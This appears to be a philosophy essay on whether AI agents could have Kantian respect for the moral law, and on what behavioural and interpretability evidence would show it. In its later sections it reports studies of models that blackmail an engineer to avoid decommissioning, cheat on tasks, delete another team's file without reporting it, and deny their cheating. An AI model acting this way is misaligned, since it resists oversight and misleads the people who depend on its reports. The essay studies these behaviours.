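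Kant considered such a motive. He says that it is beautiful to be just "from love of order", but that this is not yet the true moral maxim (5:82). Someone who kept promises only because breaking them seemed disorderly would act in conformity with duty but not from duty. McGeer's explanation may fit some people, autistic or not, but it doesn't show that autistic people in general act from love of order. Many may keep promises because they think they ought to.

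Driver's own proposal comes closer to respect. She argues that a moral agent needs to care about doing the right thing, and people can do this without catching other people's emotions. Affectivists would agree that moral agents have to care but disagree with Driver about where the caring comes from, since she bases it on desire and Kant says reason produces it.

Kennett's position is not clearly intellectualist either. Scholten van Aschat explains in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’* that Kennett's later work describes reverence for reason as a disposition to respond to moral considerations rather than a feeling of awe. But Kennett also says that people feel uncomfortable when their conduct conflicts with their principles, and that this discomfort moves them to put things right. Since the discomfort does not depend on seeing anyone else in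 distress, it is more like the displeasure Kant thought the law produces than like empathy. An affectivist could say that this discomfort is what moves Kennett's moral agents.

Even if Kennett were right about autism and empathy, the case would show that people can act morally without sympathy, as Kant had already argued with his example of the man overcome by grief. Both readings accept this and disagree only about whether such a person also needs the feeling of respect, so the case would not favour the intellectualist reading.

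The table shows what each reading implies about the cases in this section. For the booking agent, it shows what follows if the agent has a will, recognizes the law and has trained tendencies that conflict with it.

| Case | Intellectualist reading | Affectivist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Holy will | The law moves it, but it has no respect because nothing in it needs constraining. | The law moves it without a feeling because nothing in it resists. |
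| Program that gives out opening hours | It has no will, so it has neither recognition nor respect. | The verdict is the same. |
| Booking agent without feelings | Recognition can move it. It has respect if the feeling is a by-product, but not if the feeling is a component. | It has no respect, and its recognition cannot move it. |
| Booking agent with a functional feeling of respect | Recognition can move it, and the feeling does no motivating work. | It has respect if a functional feeling is enough and the feeling helps cause what it does. |
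| Psychopathy | The person may know what others call wrong without recognizing the law's authority. | The person may recognize the law but feel too little respect to act on it. |
| Prefrontal damage in adulthood | The damage may disturb recognition, or decision-making in general. | The damage may weaken the feeling that connects recognition to action. |
| Autistic moral agents | Recognition can move them, as it can move anyone else. | Recognition can move them through the feeling of respect, as it can move anyone else. |

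## How each reading changes the odds that a machine has respect

Affectivists set more conditions for respect than intellectualists do, so a machine is less likely to meet them all. The table gives a probability for each of five conditions. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Each is the probability that a machine meets that condition if it already meets the ones above it. For example, the 0.5 for R is the probability that a machine recognizes the moral law if it has a free will.

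| | Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| V | The machine has a will that is free in Kant's sense. | 0.2 |
| R | It recognizes the moral law. | 0.5 |
| S | It has sensibility. | 0.2 |
| E | Its recognition produces a feeling. | 0.9 |
| C | The feeling helps to move it. | 0.8 |

If respect is simply the moral motive, an intellectualist requires only V and R. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or one in ten. An affectivist requires all five conditions, and multiplying by the other three probabilities (0.2, 0.9 and 0.8) gives 0.0144, or about one in seventy.

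The affectivist figure can't be higher than the intellectualist one, whatever numbers we choose, because any machine that meets all five conditions also meets V and R. Likewise, a job applicant can't be more likely to both have a degree and speak Spanish than to have a degree.

This assumes that both sides mean the same thing by R. Intellectualists count knowledge as recognition only if it motivates the person. An affectivist could also count knowledge that doesn't, since the feeling supplies the motive. But even if every machine with a free will had recognition in this weaker sense, the affectivist figure would only double, to 0.0288.

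### What the word "respect" covers

About 96 per cent of the gap between 0.10 and 0.0144 depends on whether "respect" includes a feeling at all, and the rest on the dispute about what moves the agent. Kant reserves respect for beings with sensibility, and an intellectualist who follows him treats the feeling as a component of respect, but not as what moves the agent. This intellectualist requires V, R, S and E, and gets 0.018. The affectivist adds only C, and gets 0.0144.

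Although 0.018 and 0.0144 are close, the people who arrive at them disagree about how the machine works. Those who regard the feeling as a component still put the chance that the law can move the machine, with or without a feeling, at 0.1, while affectivists put it at only 0.0144.

The figure for S depends on what a feeling is. It might be 0.2 if feelings have to be experienced, or 0.7 if a functional feeling is enough. Using 0.7 raises the affectivist figure to 0.0504, about half the intellectualist's 0.10. If we also took recognition in the weaker sense for granted, the affectivist figure would reach 0.1008, closing the gap. Affectivists who want to know whether machines can have respect should therefore worry less about C than about whether feelings must be experienced.

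### Averaging over the readings

Someone who is unsure which reading is right can take a weighted average of the figures in the table. For example, with weights of 0.3 for the view that the feeling is a by-product, 0.2 for the view that it is a component, and 0.5 for the affectivist reading, the average is 0.03 + 0.0036 + 0.0072 = 0.0408, or about 4 per cent. Nearly three quarters of this comes from the by-product view, although its weight is only 0.3.

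This average combines uncertainty about what the word "respect" means with uncertainty about what moves an agent. If we ask only whether the moral law could move the machine, the component view contributes 0.2 × 0.10 instead of 0.2 × 0.018, and the average rises to 0.0572. This number is more useful for most purposes, because what we call the machine's motive doesn't affect what the machine does.

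The weights also depend on what we want to know. The sentence at 5:75, where Kant says that the feeling helps the law to influence the will, is good evidence that he was an affectivist but much weaker evidence that minds work that way. A reader could be almost certain that Kant thought feeling necessary and still think it quite likely that he was wrong. That reader should give the affectivist reading a high weight when asking whether a machine has what Kant called respect, and a lower one when asking whether a machine could do what is right because it is right.

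### How recognition and feeling depend on each other

Kant says that the feeling of respect is "inseparably connected" with the thought of the law in every finite rational being (5:80). If he is right, a machine that had sensibility and recognized the law would certainly have the feeling. E is 0.9 in the table, rather than 1, because he may be wrong.

A missing feeling is therefore evidence against recognition on either reading. Imagine 100 machines with free wills and sensibility, of which 50 recognize the law. About 5 of those 50 will lack the feeling. The other 50 will all lack it, because only recognition produces it. If we learn that one of the 100 machines lacks the feeling, the probability that it recognizes the law falls from 0.5 to 5 in 55, or about 0.09. Intellectualists have to accept this even though they think the feeling plays no part in moral motivation. Similarly, the absence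 of a fever may lead a doctor to doubt that a patient has flu, although fever does not cause flu.

The absence of the feeling is weaker evidence against recognition if we don't know whether the machine has sensibility, since a machine without sensibility would lack the feeling anyway. If the probability of sensibility (S) is 0.2 whether or not the machine recognizes the law, the probability of recognition falls only to 0.45. If S is 0.7, it falls to 0.27. People who adopt a functional account of feeling, and so think that machines can easily have feelings, should therefore treat the absence of the feeling as stronger evidence that the machine doesn't recognize the law.

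Taken literally, Kant's sentence at 5:80 makes a stronger claim, about every finite rational being. He doesn't add "that has sensibility", probably because he assumed they all have it. If they do, any machine that recognized the law would also have sensibility and the feeling of respect, so we could not combine an R of 0.5 with an S of 0.2.

Someone confident that machines can recognize the law should raise S and E to 1, which gives 0.10 on the component view and 0.08 on the affectivist reading. Someone confident that few machines have sensibility should lower R instead. If one in five machines with a free will has sensibility, and half of those recognize the law, every intellectualist reading gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the affectivist reading gives 0.016. The readings nearly agree in both cases, but the figures in the first case are five times those in the second.

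Schönecker would lower R, because on his view it depends on E. He would put S far below 0.2, and R would fall with it. The intellectualist could then no longer claim 0.10 by leaving feeling out. But Kant's texts only weakly support Schönecker's claim that we know the law through feeling, so the claim justifies only a modest reduction in R.

Fedotova (2023) argues in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* that moral feeling follows directly from having the moral law, so an autonomous being could not lack it. She is responding to Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, who argue in a chapter in Kim and Schönecker that the lack of an emotional life need not exclude robots from moral agency. They reason that we may hold psychopaths responsible despite their abnormal emotions, and that we do not hold babies responsible even though their emotions are normal. Fedotova replies that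 moral feeling can be necessary without being sufficient.

That deals with the babies but not with the psychopaths, unless psychopaths do have moral feeling, as Kant thought every human being does. But Fedotova's view is closer to her opponents' than she suggests. Benossi and Bernecker make this argument before they turn to Kant. When they apply his theory, they too say that a robot able to disobey the law would need some way for the law to affect it, as it affects us through moral feelings.

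### The argument from freedom

Both readings require a free will, so halving V halves both figures. With the numbers in the table, the intellectualist figure stays about seven times the affectivist one unless V is zero, in which case both are zero.

In *Kant on Free Will*, Pereboom (2025) defines transcendental freedom, the kind Kant has in mind, as the power to produce actions without earlier conditions causally determining how one uses it. Kant argues that the past is no longer in my control, so if past events determine my action, the action isn't in my control either (5:94). He thinks this is true even if the causes are inside me. A person who was free only in the sense that the causes of their actions were internal would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up (5:97). The booking agent's goals and calculations are also inside it, but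 for Kant that would not make it free.

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that no AI system can be a Kantian moral agent. They describe AI systems as deterministic and unable to go beyond their initial programming. In their view, these systems follow only hypothetical imperatives, which tell you what to do if you want some further end. Here the programmers choose the end, which is the users' happiness. Manna and Nath think that even the categorical imperative would become hypothetical if programmers wrote it into a machine.

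The remark about programming does not fit language models very well, because developers do not write a model's answers and often cannot predict them. But this does not make the model free in Kant's sense, because its training data and rewards are earlier causes, just as lines of code are. The randomness in how most language models generate words does not make them free either. Kant thought that an action without a cause would be "blind chance" (5:95), and Schönecker adds that even a quantum computer would not be free, since freedom is also a power to determine oneself.

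On the categorical imperative, Manna and Nath confuse the programmer's reason for installing a principle with the machine's reason for following it. Parents may teach a child to be honest so that the neighbours will think well of the family, but the child can still come to regard honesty as binding whatever the neighbours think.

They also object that an AI system cannot choose to do otherwise. This is not decisive for Kant, who says that God is free despite being unable to do anything but what is best, because the action comes entirely from God (6:50n). Pereboom notes that Kant thinks human obligation requires the power to act or refrain. But freedom itself depends on where the action comes from, and the more serious arguments against machines are about the source of their actions.

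### Does having a maker rule out freedom?

Fedotova argues that a machine's will is the will of the people who developed it. Its goals are theirs, and they treat any unexpected behavior as a fault and correct it. She compares the machine to the automata of Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century inventor who built a mechanical flute player. Kant mentions these automata too (5:101). He says that if the ultimate cause of our actions lay in "an alien hand", we would be like one of Vaucanson's figures, wound up by a supreme craftsman. We might be able to think, but our sense of acting spontaneously would be an illusion.

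Benossi and Bernecker apply the same phrase to robots, saying that the moral law comes from an alien hand whether engineers build it into a robot or the robot learns it from experience. They also consider a less demanding idea of autonomy from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which autonomous beings do not create the moral law but make it binding on themselves. Benossi and Bernecker think robots seem unable to do even this.

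However, the less demanding idea weakens Benossi and Bernecker's argument. If a being can be autonomous without creating the law, it should not matter that a robot got the law from someone else. They need another reason why the robot could not bind itself to what it had learned. They suggest that robots follow rules blindly instead of acting on their own idea of a rule. This may be true of many robots, but then the obstacle is their lack of a will in Kant's sense rather than the fact that someone made them.

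Kant did not think that having a maker rules out freedom, because he thought God had made us. He raised the example of the automaton to explain how we could still be free. His answer, as Fedotova reports, is that God creates us as we are in ourselves but does not cause our actions. Kant also says we cannot understand how a physical process could produce a free being, but that we must still regard children as free persons whom their parents brought into the world (6:280–281). So a free being can have a physical origin, even if we can't explain how.

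Engineers have more control than parents, since they can choose a machine's goals and change them later. Yet upbringing also shapes what people care about, and Kant says that virtue "can and must be taught" (6:477). Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar, thinks people need moral training before they can apply the categorical imperative. Fedotova objects that a will trained from outside would not be autonomous, but by that standard most well-brought-up people would not be autonomous either.

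In *Autonomous Reboot*, White argues, in response to the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, that we have a duty to create fully autonomous machines. Tonkens had argued that a machine has no free will if the rules in its program determine everything it does, and that a machine that was free in Kant's sense could act immorally, which its designers don't want.

Fedotova complains that White ignores the machines' lack of autonomy. White does discuss autonomy, starting with ancient Greek cities that lived by their own laws. But a machine could govern itself in that sense even if earlier causes determined its every action, so self-government of that kind would not satisfy Kant. Tonkens also gives a practical reason to keep V low. If freedom depended on design, companies that want reliable products would have a motive to leave it out.

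### Natural causes determine human actions too

The best reply to the argument from freedom is that it would also apply to human beings. Kant allows that people may be free as things in themselves even though natural causes determine their actions as appearances, so determinism in nature cannot by itself show that machines lack freedom.

Fedotova answers that AI exists only in the world of appearances, while human beings also belong to the world of things in themselves. But for Kant, anything that appears to us, even a stone, is also something in itself. Fedotova would therefore have to show that a machine, as it is in itself, has no freedom, and Kant denies that we can know what things are like in themselves.

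The reply gives us no reason to think that a machine is free, however, since it works just as well for the turnspit. Pereboom emphasizes that even for human beings, Kant claims to establish only that we can think of ourselves as free without contradiction, not that we are free, or even that freedom is really possible. Pereboom also points out that a belief can be consistent and still incredible. There is no contradiction in supposing that beings from another planet will enslave humanity within a year, but he can't bring himself to believe it. It is about as hard to believe that a turnspit is free.

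Kant's positive reasons for believing in freedom are practical. We can regard ourselves as morally obligated and responsible for what we do only if we think of ourselves as free. Pereboom considers these reasons controversial. Even if they are good, they apply to a being that is conscious of obligation, so they would support a machine's freedom only if the machine recognized the moral law. Our evidence for V therefore has to come largely from our evidence for R.

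Kant connects freedom and the law even more closely when he writes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same (4:447). Since he also thinks that everyone who is under the law is aware of it, he would put R much closer to 1 for a machine that already had a free will. With R at 1, both figures double, the intellectualist one to 0.20 and the affectivist one to 0.0288. But anyone who doubts that a machine could recognize the law also has to doubt that it could be free, and should lower V.

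There may be a less demanding way to understand V. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* quotes Kant's claim that a being that can act only "under the idea of freedom" is for that reason really free in a practical respect. If the booking agent could not decide what to tell the clinic without regarding the decision as its own, the moral law would hold for it just as if someone had proved that it was free. This seems the most promising way to defend a higher value for V. But writing "the choice is mine" would not be enough, because the agent would have to be unable to act without the idea of freedom.

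Kant's thinking automaton also has a sense of its own spontaneity, and Kant calls that sense an illusion. He could say that we can't rule out the same illusion in ourselves by theoretical means, but have to act as free beings anyway. In that case, a machine that really had to decide under the idea of freedom would be in our position.

Weakening V further by replacing freedom with ordinary self-control or flexible planning would be a mistake. Kant says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that we know practical freedom through experience, which might suggest that psychologists could test for it. But Geismann argues in *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy* that Kant did not mean a "naturalized" freedom of this kind. People who think Kant asked for too much can use a naturalized V. Setting it at 0.8 changes the figures to 0.40 and 0.0576, but these no longer apply to respect as Kant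 understood it.

### If no machine is free

If V is zero, no machine has respect on either reading. On Kant's view, R would also fail, because a machine without freedom could work out what the moral law requires but could not be right to think itself bound by it. Fedotova concludes that developers should not try to build moral machines but should make sure their machines obey the laws of the state.

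Yet zero is hard to justify, because if we cannot know what things are like in themselves, we can't be certain whether a machine has freedom. Someone who puts V at 0.01 gets 0.005 for the intellectualist reading and 0.00072 for the affectivist one, so the intellectualist figure is still about seven times as high.

Even if no machine is free, the dispute still matters for human beings, and a version of it remains for machines. The booking agent might rank a principle against lying above all its other aims, which would resemble recognition. It might also have a functional feeling that weakened those other aims. Neither state would be respect, but we could ask whether the agent would still tell the truth if someone removed the feeling and kept the ranking.

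## What would count as evidence of recognition

In the *Groundwork* (4:407), Kant says that experience cannot establish with complete certainty even a single case in which a person acted from duty. Even if we examine ourselves closely and find no motive except duty that was strong enough for the sacrifice we made, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. He adds that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have.

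Even the man who confesses his secret wrong may have wanted relief from the secret, or wanted to think of himself as brave. His confession is still some evidence that he acted from duty, because he was worse off for it and nobody would have known if he had kept quiet. Such evidence can raise or lower our confidence without settling the matter, and we should not expect more of it for machines.

### Why correct verdicts are not enough

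A program can apply Kant's test to a maxim. Thomas Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) was one of the first attempts to work out how. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) presents a logic called FULL, which treats a maxim as an action together with a purpose. In Olson's main example, Karli plans to get money for travel by promising her friend Jan to repay a loan that she doesn't intend to repay.

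The logic replaces the names with variables, which turns the maxim into a law that everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise to someone. It then assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and checks whether a contradiction follows. The check relies on ordinary facts, such as that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. As with Kant's lying promise, nobody would believe Karli if everyone did the same. She would therefore will a world in which her promise both does and does not get her the money, so her maxim is impermissible.

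Because FULL takes account of purposes, it can forbid Karli to cut Jan with a knife to get a job they have both applied for, and permit a surgeon to cut Jan to save her life. Nobody has to list surgery as an exception. However, a person has to supply the maxim, and Olson admits that a murder might pass the test under the description "destroys a collection of cells". Olson also supplies the premise that people believe promises only if nobody breaks them. This is too strict, because real promising survives a good deal of lying, as Powers had already noted.

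Better descriptions and facts would still not show that a program recognized the moral law. Olson wants artificial agents to do the right thing for the right reasons, but FULL evaluates whatever purpose someone writes into the maxim and does not reveal the purpose of the agent using it. Kant's self-interested merchant could use FULL to find out which business practices look honest. A program could also prove that lying is impermissible yet have no tendency to avoid it.

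Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense but argues that they can still follow Kantian principles. A child may tell the truth by imitating her parents, or because they forbid her to lie, and her action is good although she is not yet a full moral agent. Sanwoolu proposes training AI on the conduct of people who reason as Kant recommends, so that it simulates forming and testing maxims.

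Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini for a Kantian judgment of a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini produced a maxim and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone acted on it. Sanwoolu calls this a simulation because Gemini considered consequences rather than whether the man could will the maxim as a law, and showed no sense of duty.

Simulation may be enough if developers only want good conduct in ordinary circumstances. But Sanwoolu's proposal leaves out what would keep the system to its principles when it could gain by dropping them. Two children might behave identically for years, one telling the truth to please her parents and the other because she understands what is wrong with lying. The first may start lying when her parents are away, while the second still has a reason to tell the truth.

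### Four marks of recognition

To tell these children apart, we need situations in which imitation, obedience and recognition would lead to different actions. The definition of recognition suggests what to look for. An agent that takes the moral law to have authority over all its other aims should keep a moral norm even when breaking it would serve those aims. Because the authority belongs to the law, the agent should act the same way no matter who commands it or who is watching. It should also extend the norm to new cases in which the reason behind it applies. Finally, if recognition moves the agent, the reason it gives for an action should be the one that produced the action.

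A well-trained machine without recognition could show any of these marks to some extent, so the strength of the evidence from a test depends on how likely such a machine would be to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a probability of 0.5 that a machine recognizes the law. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test of honesty, and if it is only well trained, it has an 80 per cent chance. Passing then raises the probability of recognition to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54, and failing lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. If a machine that was only well trained had just a 20 per cent chance of passing, a pass would raise the probability to about 0.83. The most useful tests are therefore those that a machine relying on training alone would probably fail.

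Researchers can put a machine through the same decision thousands of times and change a single sentence. This gives them an advantage over anyone who wonders about the man with the secret, because he confesses only once.

### When breaking the norm pays

The obvious test is to offer the machine a reward for doing wrong. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine language models play repeated games in which the moral choice was less profitable. In one game, the model runs a company and decides each month whether to respect its users' privacy. If it and its rival both respect privacy, they share the market equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 per cent of the users. If both violate it, the market shrinks, but each still does better than if it alone had respected privacy. Other games involved a contract to report earnings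 truthfully and a choice between cheap and environmentally safe production.

The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models cooperated more than they did in a version of the games without moral content, where GPT-4o-mini's figure was 32.8 per cent. The moral content evidently influenced them, but they often chose profit instead. We would expect this if the models treated the norm as one aim among others. McCarty could reply that an agent with respect for the moral law may also give in to temptation.

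The scores are hard to interpret for two further reasons. In half of the games, the opponent always defected, and a person might reasonably think that a partner who breaks a contract releases them from it. The researchers also gave the models no explicit goals, so a model might have kept to the norm because it had no interest in profit for the norm to override.

The conflict is clearer in a test used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model with a goal to pursue learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that conceded that using this information "could be considered blackmail" but decided to use it, because decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, its "primary directive". The model named the norm but ranked its assigned goal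 above it. A booking agent that thought its job entitled it to tell any lie would reason in much the same way.

More recent results show that some models rarely break the rules even when a shortcut is available. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives a figure of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

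The high rates of cheating are stronger evidence about recognition than the low ones. A model that cheats in most runs does not treat the rule against cheating as having authority over finishing the task, unless it fails to see that it is cheating. A model that almost never cheats may recognize the rule's authority, but thorough training against cheating would produce the same low rate.

### Who commands and who is watching

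The man with the secret confesses although nobody has ordered him to and nobody would otherwise find out. Researchers can test a machine for this kind of independence by varying the orders, penalties and observers while keeping everything else the same.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, in 1,518 runs. The models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time when the instructions didn't mention cheating. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still cheated under these instructions, and the stricter wording made four models cheat more.

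The strictest instructions also told the models what counted as cheating, so we can't conclude that most of the models held back only because of the command and the threat. A student who looks up an answer is not defying a rule if nobody has said that the exam is closed-book. A more informative test would give every model the full list of forbidden methods and vary only the penalty. A model that recognized a norm against cheating would behave the same with or without the threat.

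*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment that did vary whether agents believed they were being monitored. The 1,260 agents shared a chat channel and had instructions not to post about their own tasks. Of those who believed that someone was monitoring the channel, 6.3 per cent broke the rule, compared with 3.2 per cent of the others. If only the fear of detection had kept the agents in line, we would expect the opposite. Still, only 60 agents posted anything, and most of the posts came from one model. The mention of monitoring may also have drawn attention to the channel. Finally, a rule about where to post is closer to an office regulation than to a moral norm.

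Other agents can matter even when they have no power to command. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* also found that 13.7 per cent of agents that cheated called it normal practice after another agent sent a message in favour of cheating, against 3.4 per cent when the other agent was silent. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode", meaning to write the expected answer into a program instead of solving the problem. Kant would not accept this excuse, because his test is whether everyone *could* act on a maxim as a law, and a team's acting on it does not show that everyone could.

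*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that AI coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone did cheat in teams once the system had accepted one case of cheating. A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but most agents still cheated. Imitation cannot fully account for this, because a single sentence explaining how the system accepted work was enough to make lone agents cheat, with no example to copy. They seem to have responded to what they could get away with, as the merchant might if he learned that nobody checked his prices.

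The moral law holds for every rational being, so an agent that recognized it should obey it whatever name the agent is given. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the test scenario was not called Claude. They suspect the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If they are right, the result may reflect the model's principles less than whether it took the situation to be real. But it still suggests that training had tied good behaviour to a particular character.

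### New cases and the same reason

The agent that books medical appointments may have learned never to tell a clinic that a routine case is urgent. A new case would let it create the same false impression using only true statements, for instance by mentioning a hospital visit without saying that it was ten years ago. An agent that understood what is wrong with the lie would refuse to do this too, while one that had only learned to avoid false sentences might not.

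Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, in a *Nature* paper of February 2026, draw a related distinction between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Performance roughly corresponds to acting in conformity with duty. Competence comes closer to acting from duty but is not the same, because someone who helps a stranger out of sympathy also responds to a morally relevant consideration, the stranger's need. To show recognition, we would also have to show that the consideration had authority over the agent's other aims.

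*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests for competence by rewording the same case. Nine models each faced three dilemmas, with five wordings and five levels of stakes per dilemma, over 10,500 trials per model. In one dilemma, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The rewordings kept every morally relevant fact, yet they shifted the rate at which a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the shift exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma.

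Both options in each dilemma were defensible, so some hesitation would be understandable. But a model that almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another is responding to a morally irrelevant feature of the text rather than hesitating.

Consistent behavior can also be misleading evidence of recognition. In another dilemma, a customer asks a financial company about its data policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details, and continued to do so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Disclosing the details was meant to inform the customer. Since it no longer did so in these circumstances, continuing looks more like habit than recognition of a reason.

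Other studies are more favourable to the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on variations of 1,000 short cases and gives an optimistic account of their ability to pick out what is morally relevant. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading models' lists of what a good moral analysis should cover included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in lists written by people. These results are compatible with those of Libert and colleagues, because it is possible to notice a consideration without acting on it, as when a man knows that he owes a confession but keeps his secret.

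Training experiments allow a more direct comparison between reasons and habits. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

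Another training set contained examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who did. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Advice given to someone else seems more likely to carry over to the model's own conduct if the model has learned something general, such as why blackmail is wrong. If training could only instil habits, practice on cases similar to the test should have helped most.

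However, one method that helped added no reasons. The researchers put descriptions of software tools into training conversations that did not need them, and this also made the model behave better in the tests. Fictional stories about admirable AIs helped too, although nobody wrote them with blackmail in mind. The stories did describe their characters' reasons, but the model may only have learned to play a good character in a wider range of situations. A person who imitated a saint in everything would also behave well in new cases, but might not understand why the saint acted as she did.

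Training on cases that resemble the test can also produce good behaviour only in such cases. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Habits are usually tied to contexts in this way, but an agent that took honesty to have authority over its other aims would have no reason to be honest only in the contexts where it had been trained.

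### Is the stated reason the real one?

A machine can usually give a reason for what it did, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the action. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, proposes judging models by the quality and consistency of their moral reasoning as well as by their conclusions. This is better than just counting correct verdicts, but a model could write an excellent argument against lying and tell the truth for some other reason.

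Models are also not always truthful about their own conduct. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If a model can deny what it did, we should be cautious about accepting its explanation of why it did something good.

The training in *Teaching Claude Why* makes a model's explanations harder to use as evidence of recognition. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model writes for the user, and they selected and rewrote these explanations to improve them. A model trained this way will probably give better reasons whether or not those reasons produce its actions.

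In one of their transcripts, a model trained on the advice examples refused to blackmail Kyle and gave several reasons. One was that coercing someone to preserve itself would be unethical, which could be a case of recognizing the law. Another was that it needed to demonstrate that it would accept legitimate oversight, which is closer to the merchant's concern for his reputation. Either reason could have produced the refusal. Researchers could repeat the test after telling the model that nobody would ever learn what it had decided. If it then chose blackmail, the second reason had probably produced the original refusal.

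A similar test would suit the booking agent. Suppose it says it won't call a routine case urgent because clinics would stop believing callers if everyone did so. Now suppose one clinic's phone system is faulty, and the clinic has asked all callers to say "urgent" to reach the receptionist. Saying the word there deceives nobody, and everyone could do it. An agent moved by the reason it gave would say "urgent" to this clinic and still refuse to say it to others. An agent that had only learned to avoid the word would refuse in both cases.

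Passing this test would show that the agent's behaviour depended on whether anyone would be deceived. But its developers might have rewarded it for drawing this distinction, and the agent might have drawn the distinction to win their approval. To rule that out, they would have to offer approval for the lie and see whether the agent still refused to tell it.

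## What would count as evidence of the feeling

Suppose the agent that books medical appointments passes every test of recognition. It won't call a routine case urgent, however much its user would gain, even when its developers reward the lie. An affectivist would still want to know whether a feeling helped to move it. We can't tell from the agent's conduct, because habit or recognition alone might lead it to refuse in the same way. Researchers would have to find the feeling inside the agent, change it, and see what the agent does.

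### The signature of respect

On Kant's account, respect comes from recognizing the moral law. An agent might also be uneasy about lying because it feared a penalty or wanted approval, so its unease counts as respect only if it would arise without that fear or desire. Respect begins with displeasure, as the law restrains the agent's other aims, and leads to esteem for the law. It can vary in strength, and it helps the agent do right by weakening the aims that compete with the law.

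All affectivists require the state to come from recognition of the moral law and to contribute to action, but they differ on how much the other features matter. McCarty requires the state to vary in strength, and Frierson requires it to have a regular effect. Walschots would expect the agent to sometimes lie despite having it. The order of humiliation and esteem matters to Ware but not to Zinkin, who treats them as one change.

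Respect is harder to detect than emotion in general because it combines displeasure and esteem. Kant says it is so little a pleasure that we give way to it only reluctantly, and so little a displeasure that, once we have laid self-conceit aside, we never tire of contemplating the law (5:77). Fear, guilt and frustration are unpleasant, while relief and pride are pleasant. An agent that felt any one of these when it refused to lie would give evidence of emotion, but not of respect.

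Displeasure followed by pleasure would not be enough either. The agent might be frustrated at losing an early appointment and then relieved when another clinic offered one. In respect, the same recognition of the moral law produces both feelings, and the esteem doesn't depend on getting what one wanted. The esteem should appear even if the user has to wait another month.

### Emotion-like states in a language model

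The best evidence that language models have states that work somewhat like feelings comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as desperation and calm. They then recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) while it read the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that goes with that emotion. Researchers can "steer" the model by adding the vector as it runs to strengthen the state, or subtracting the vector to suppress it.

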